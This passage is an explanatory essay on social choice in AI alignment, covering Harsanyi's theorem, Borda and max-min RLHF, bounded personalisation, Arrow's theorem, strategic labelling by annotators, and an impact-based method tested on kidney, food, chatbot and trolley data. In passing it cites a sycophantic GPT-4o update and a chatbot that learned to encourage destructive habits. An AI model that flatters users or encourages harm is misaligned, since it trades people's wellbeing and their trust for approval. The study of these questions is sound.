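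Many requests fall between those that affect only the user and those that mostly affect other people. A recipe mainly affects the person who cooks it, while a message to an ex-partner affects someone who never spoke to the chatbot. A developer also needs a default answer for users it knows nothing about.

### The case for average utility

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that many people take as an argument for maximising average utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give its premises as applied to an AI system:

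- Each person's preferences between uncertain prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions under which a person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.
- The AI system's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the AI system.

People must also agree about how likely each outcome is. It follows that the system's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum,

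U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

with weights that don't depend on x.

Other formulas fail because they can rank an outcome above one that everyone prefers. Suppose outcome A is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, outcome B is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and outcome C is worth 0.4 to both. A system that scores each outcome by the utility of whoever does worse gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 0.4, so it ranks C above a coin toss between A and B. But the coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 for each person, so Ana and Ben both prefer it to C.

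Someone who cares about fairness can reject the second premise instead. A system could be indifferent between A and B and still prefer the coin toss to either, because the toss gives both people a chance. This preference violates the axioms, but it doesn't seem unreasonable.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because a risk-neutral person with an equal chance of being anyone affected would want the highest average. A more cautious person would give extra weight to the worst positions.

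Weighting people equally also requires a common unit for their utilities. If Ana prefers A by 1 and Ben prefers B by 2, the sum favours B. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 3 changes none of her choices, but the sum now favours A. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a unit, since a gap of 1 means that a person picks the answer with the higher utility 73% of the time. But this unit treats consistency as strength of feeling, so a distracted annotator's strong preference can count for less than a careful annotator's mild one.

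Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. Some comparisons are still easy. In their example, one person's severe illness outweighs the inconvenience to another of wearing a mask. Most people would also agree that a poor student's need for a grant outweighs a rich student's boredom at reading about the grant. It is much harder to say whether one reader loves sad poems more than another loves funny ones.

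The premise about people's preferences is also doubtful. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions hold in practice. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the choices are complex. Defenders of the theorem can reply that it concerns the preferences people would have after reflection, but then annotators' quick choices are only indirect evidence of what the system should maximise.

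### Answers that few people object to

The Borda rule avoids comparing how strongly people hold their preferences, because each person contributes only a percentile rank. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Such a compromise is attractive when people have to share an answer, such as the text of a public notice or a chatbot's default reply about abortion. A third of the readers would love the funny poem, but the other two-thirds would get nothing from it.

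The plain poem is nobody's first choice, so it also illustrates the criticism that shared answers are bland. That criticism is strongest when people could have had separate answers. If they have to share one, the plain poem's average utility is only 0.3 lower than the best available, and every group gets something. This compromise would look worse if readers valued the plain poem at 0.5.

An answer can have a high Borda score even if some people strongly object to it, since an answer that badly hurts 5% of people can still win 95% of its comparisons. A developer who wants to rule out such answers needs an explicit protection, such as a veto, a minimum utility for each group, or a requirement for support from both sides, like the one in Community Notes.

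### Protecting the worst-off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training for whichever group does worst. Their method first sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model r_u to each group u, alternating between the two steps. It then looks for the language model π that achieves

max over π of min over u of E[r_u(x,y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The case for this starts from what pooling does to small groups. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the parameters of a pooled reward model differ from those of a group's own reward model by at least

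ε · (1 − s) / (4D),

where s is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences stand out from other groups', and D limits the size of the features that describe an answer. The minimum error is therefore larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about conciseness. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

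Max-min sets no limit on how much other groups must give up for the worst-off group. If a change would give 99 groups an extra 10 units each and take 0.1 from the worst-off group, a developer who follows max-min has to reject it. The worst-off group is also hard to identify because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores could stop it from counting as the worst-off, so the developer has to choose a baseline, such as how well each group did under the base model. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

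### Each user's own preference, within limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that supposedly general models are already personalised, but to the wrong people. RLHF datasets typically came from fewer than 100 crowdworkers, and in one OpenAI project five contractors supplied half the data. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". A model that learned from its own users could instead adapt to their style, values and existing knowledge. Users would spend less effort getting what they want and have more control, and groups missing from the crowdworker pool would gain a say.

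Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. A more useful model may encourage over-reliance, and a more empathetic one may lead people to treat it as human. A model that adapts to someone's values can reinforce their biases, and across a society this could increase polarisation. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose limits at three levels:

- Governments or international bodies set restrictions that nobody can override.
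- The company adds its own restrictions and requirements.
- Users adjust the model within those limits.

Personalisation reduces the number of decisions people have to make together, but some remain because the first two levels apply to every user. Limits that protect other people are the easiest to justify. It is harder to say how far a company should restrict answers that a user wants but that may harm only that user, such as the encouragement that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to give people with destructive habits.

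### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the target. They point out that annotators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves. Someone with no interest in tax can still recognise a clear explanation of it. On this view, the annotator's choice is evidence about a standard, and the developer should train the model to meet the standard that suits the model's role.

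They suggest several such standards for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one context carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It gives more weight to the person's values than to a passing request, and it refuses to harm others. These standards give a reason to reject the sycophantic GPT-4o update, even though users in the A/B tests seemed to like it.

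The norms also affect whose judgment should count. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these answers measure enjoyment, and that copyright holders might still deserve a veto. For judgments of harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, who often know more about it. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, they will outvote those who do. The majority is a better guide when a standard gives annotators a question with a right answer that most can recognise, as the jury theorem requires.

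The main reply is that people disagree about norms too, including what counts as helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that people can agree on a few standards more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can use separate systems. Where people don't agree, a developer could use the norms they would agree to if they negotiated. The last suggestion is the weakest, because the developer has to guess the result of a negotiation that never happened, and may guess in its own favour. Using norms reduces the disagreement, but the developer still needs a rule for combining the judgments that conflict.

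### Arrow's theorem and the choice of rule

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to openly choose the rule for combining people's preferences, instead of letting the training loss determine it. One proposal is to have a jury rank several answers, combine the rankings with a stated voting rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to predict individuals' ratings from their characteristics, simulate a representative sample of the population, and combine the simulated ratings with a stated formula.

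They show how much the choice can matter with an example of 23 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda rule awards 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A third rule, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

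Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the early 1950s, explains why no rule stands out as the right one. Suppose a rule turns people's rankings of at least three answers into a collective ranking, and that

- it works for every possible combination of rankings
- the collective ranking is complete and has no cycles
- if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B
- the order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

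Arrow proved that the only such rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

The theorem doesn't rule out a sensible training target. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the usual response is to relax the last condition. The Borda rule does this, which is why adding more copies of C to the comparison pool can change whether A or B comes first. Average utility breaks the condition too, because it uses strengths of preference as well as rankings. If some people start to feel more strongly about A and B, the order of the two can change even though every ranking stays the same. Using strengths also brings back the problem of comparing them between people.

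Developers can also avoid the theorem's limits when preferences have a simple structure. If people disagree only about length, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal length, majority preferences among an odd number of people never form a cycle. A language model also doesn't need a collective ranking, since it can give different answers on different occasions. If each user can have a separate answer, the theorem doesn't apply, because there is no collective choice to make.

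Dai and Fleisig add that some of the classical conditions don't fit RLHF well, where a tiny difference in score may not matter. They still think it is worth asking which kinds of agreement a reward model should reflect.

### Gaining from a false label

An annotator who knows how a developer combines judgments may get a result she prefers by misreporting her own. In the five-person example from earlier sections, three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. One of A's supporters might help A by pretending to prefer C to B.

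| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points if everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| One of A's supporters reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two of A's supporters report A, C, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If RLHF pushes hard towards the highest score and the base model gives each answer equally often, training on the honest labels makes the language model give B almost every time. If one annotator who doesn't want C falsely labels it better than B, A and B tie, so the model gives A about half the time. If a second such annotator does the same, A clearly wins and C still loses.

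Annotators can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an annotator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to her own view. The median stays at 6 for any score she reports below 6, so using the median removes this incentive. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable rule for choosing a single winner from three or more options is always immune to misreporting.

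Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behaviour a less urgent problem in RLHF, which has a vast number of possible answers and produces a scoring rule. They cite work on a simpler classification task in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. On a public voting site, that would be a lot of people, but in Anthropic's early data about 20 workers once supplied 80% of the comparisons, so two or three of them could have accounted for 10% of the comparisons. Paid annotators usually have little to gain from changing a chatbot's behaviour, but a company or a political campaign might have more.

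### Choosing a model by its effects on people

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a way to compare several of these targets directly. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. For a choice z between two options, let α_z be the difference in their features and p_z the probability that the AI system picks the first. The system's impact is

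ψ = E_z[α_z · (p_z − ½)],

which is how much the features of the chosen options change, on average, compared with tossing a coin. For kidneys, ψ might show that recipients gain two more years of life but have waited six months less. A person with feature weights θ_n then gets a benefit of θ_n · ψ.

A short list of numbers therefore determines how the system affects everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that each impact inside it corresponds to essentially one setting of the model. A developer can first decide how the benefits should be distributed and then work out which model produces that distribution. Maximising average utility becomes a linear optimisation problem, with or without a guaranteed minimum for each person.

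Such a minimum can greatly reduce what others gain. Suppose that in a single choice, Ana gains 4 from the first option and Ben loses 1. Compared with a coin toss, always picking that option gives Ana +2 and Ben −0.5. If the developer promises that Ben will lose no more than 0.1 relative to the coin toss, the system can pick it only 60% of the time, and Ana's gain falls to 0.4. Compared with always picking the first option, Ben is better off by 0.4 and Ana is worse off by 1.6. Max-min, which Wojtowicz and colleagues treat as the highest minimum that everyone can have, would leave both with the coin toss. Over many choices the conflict may be milder, because Ben can lose on one and gain on another.

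They also study random dictatorship, in which the system draws a person at random for each choice and does what that person would want. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a report matters only when the person who gave it is drawn, and then an honest report gets them their preferred option. A single model can match the lottery's average effects, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need to draw a person each time.

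However, random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier grant example, 20% of students gain 10 from a paragraph about the grant and 80% lose 1. Random dictatorship includes the paragraph 20% of the time, for an average benefit of 1.2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.36. Including it every time would give +0.6. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion of random dictatorship has no upper limit.

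Ordinary RLHF can come close to this lottery. The fitted model has the same average effects as a random dictatorship if annotators always choose the option they value more, each annotator has the same share of the labels on every question, and the system faces the same questions in use as in training. This result covers choices between two options, made with the fitted probabilities, so it doesn't contradict the Borda example, in which RLHF pushed hard towards one of three answers. When annotators choose with some noise, they can gain influence by exaggerating. Someone who would normally pick her preferred option 73% of the time does better by picking it every time.

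### Kidneys, food, chatbot answers and trolley problems

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to four datasets of people's choices. In the kidney data, people chose between patients who differed in features such as expected years of life gained and waiting time. In the food data, 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which recipients should get donations. The chatbot data came from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. The trolley data came from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose which group of characters to save. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and calculated the outcome under each rule, but did not deploy a system.

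| Choices | Average split between the two options | Average benefit lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | about 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | about 80–20 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | about 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | about 70–30 | 41.8% |

The last column compares random dictatorship with the rule that maximises average utility. The losses are far below the worst case and shrink as people agree more. If every choice had mattered equally on average, an 83–17 split would have produced a 34% loss. The actual loss for kidneys was less than half that, so the majorities must have been larger on the choices with more at stake.

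For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which features counted in an option's favour but weighted them differently. They could still disagree about a particular choice, such as one between a recipient in greater need and a closer one. For chatbot answers and trolley problems, people often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

On the chatbot data, some annotators did worse than they would have with a coin toss under all three main rules: average utility, RLHF and random dictatorship. Guaranteed minimums removed the largest losses but lowered the average benefit, and higher minimums lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for most of this reduction. Removing one of them from the data left everyone else better off, which shows how much the others lost when that person was protected.

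The estimates for trolley problems are much less reliable than those for kidneys. In a check on 200 Moral Machine participants, the fitted weights predicted 60% of new choices correctly, but their average loss was 1.0, worse than the 0.69 from giving both options a 50% chance every time. For kidneys, where people made hundreds of choices each, the weights predicted 88% of new choices. The noisy trolley estimates probably make people look more different than they are, so the 41.8% may be too high. In all four datasets, the scale of each person's utilities depends on how consistently that person chose, so the averages give more weight to consistent people.

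Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives power to whoever sets the weights and minimums, but add that ordinary RLHF already sets the weights, less visibly, through the choice of annotators. Somebody has to choose the weights for kidneys and food donations, because each kidney or delivery can go to only one recipient. The 26% figure for chatbot answers compares two ways of giving everyone the same model. Many of the 2,387 annotators could have received different answers without affecting anyone else, so a developer who knew their preferences could have done better than either shared model.
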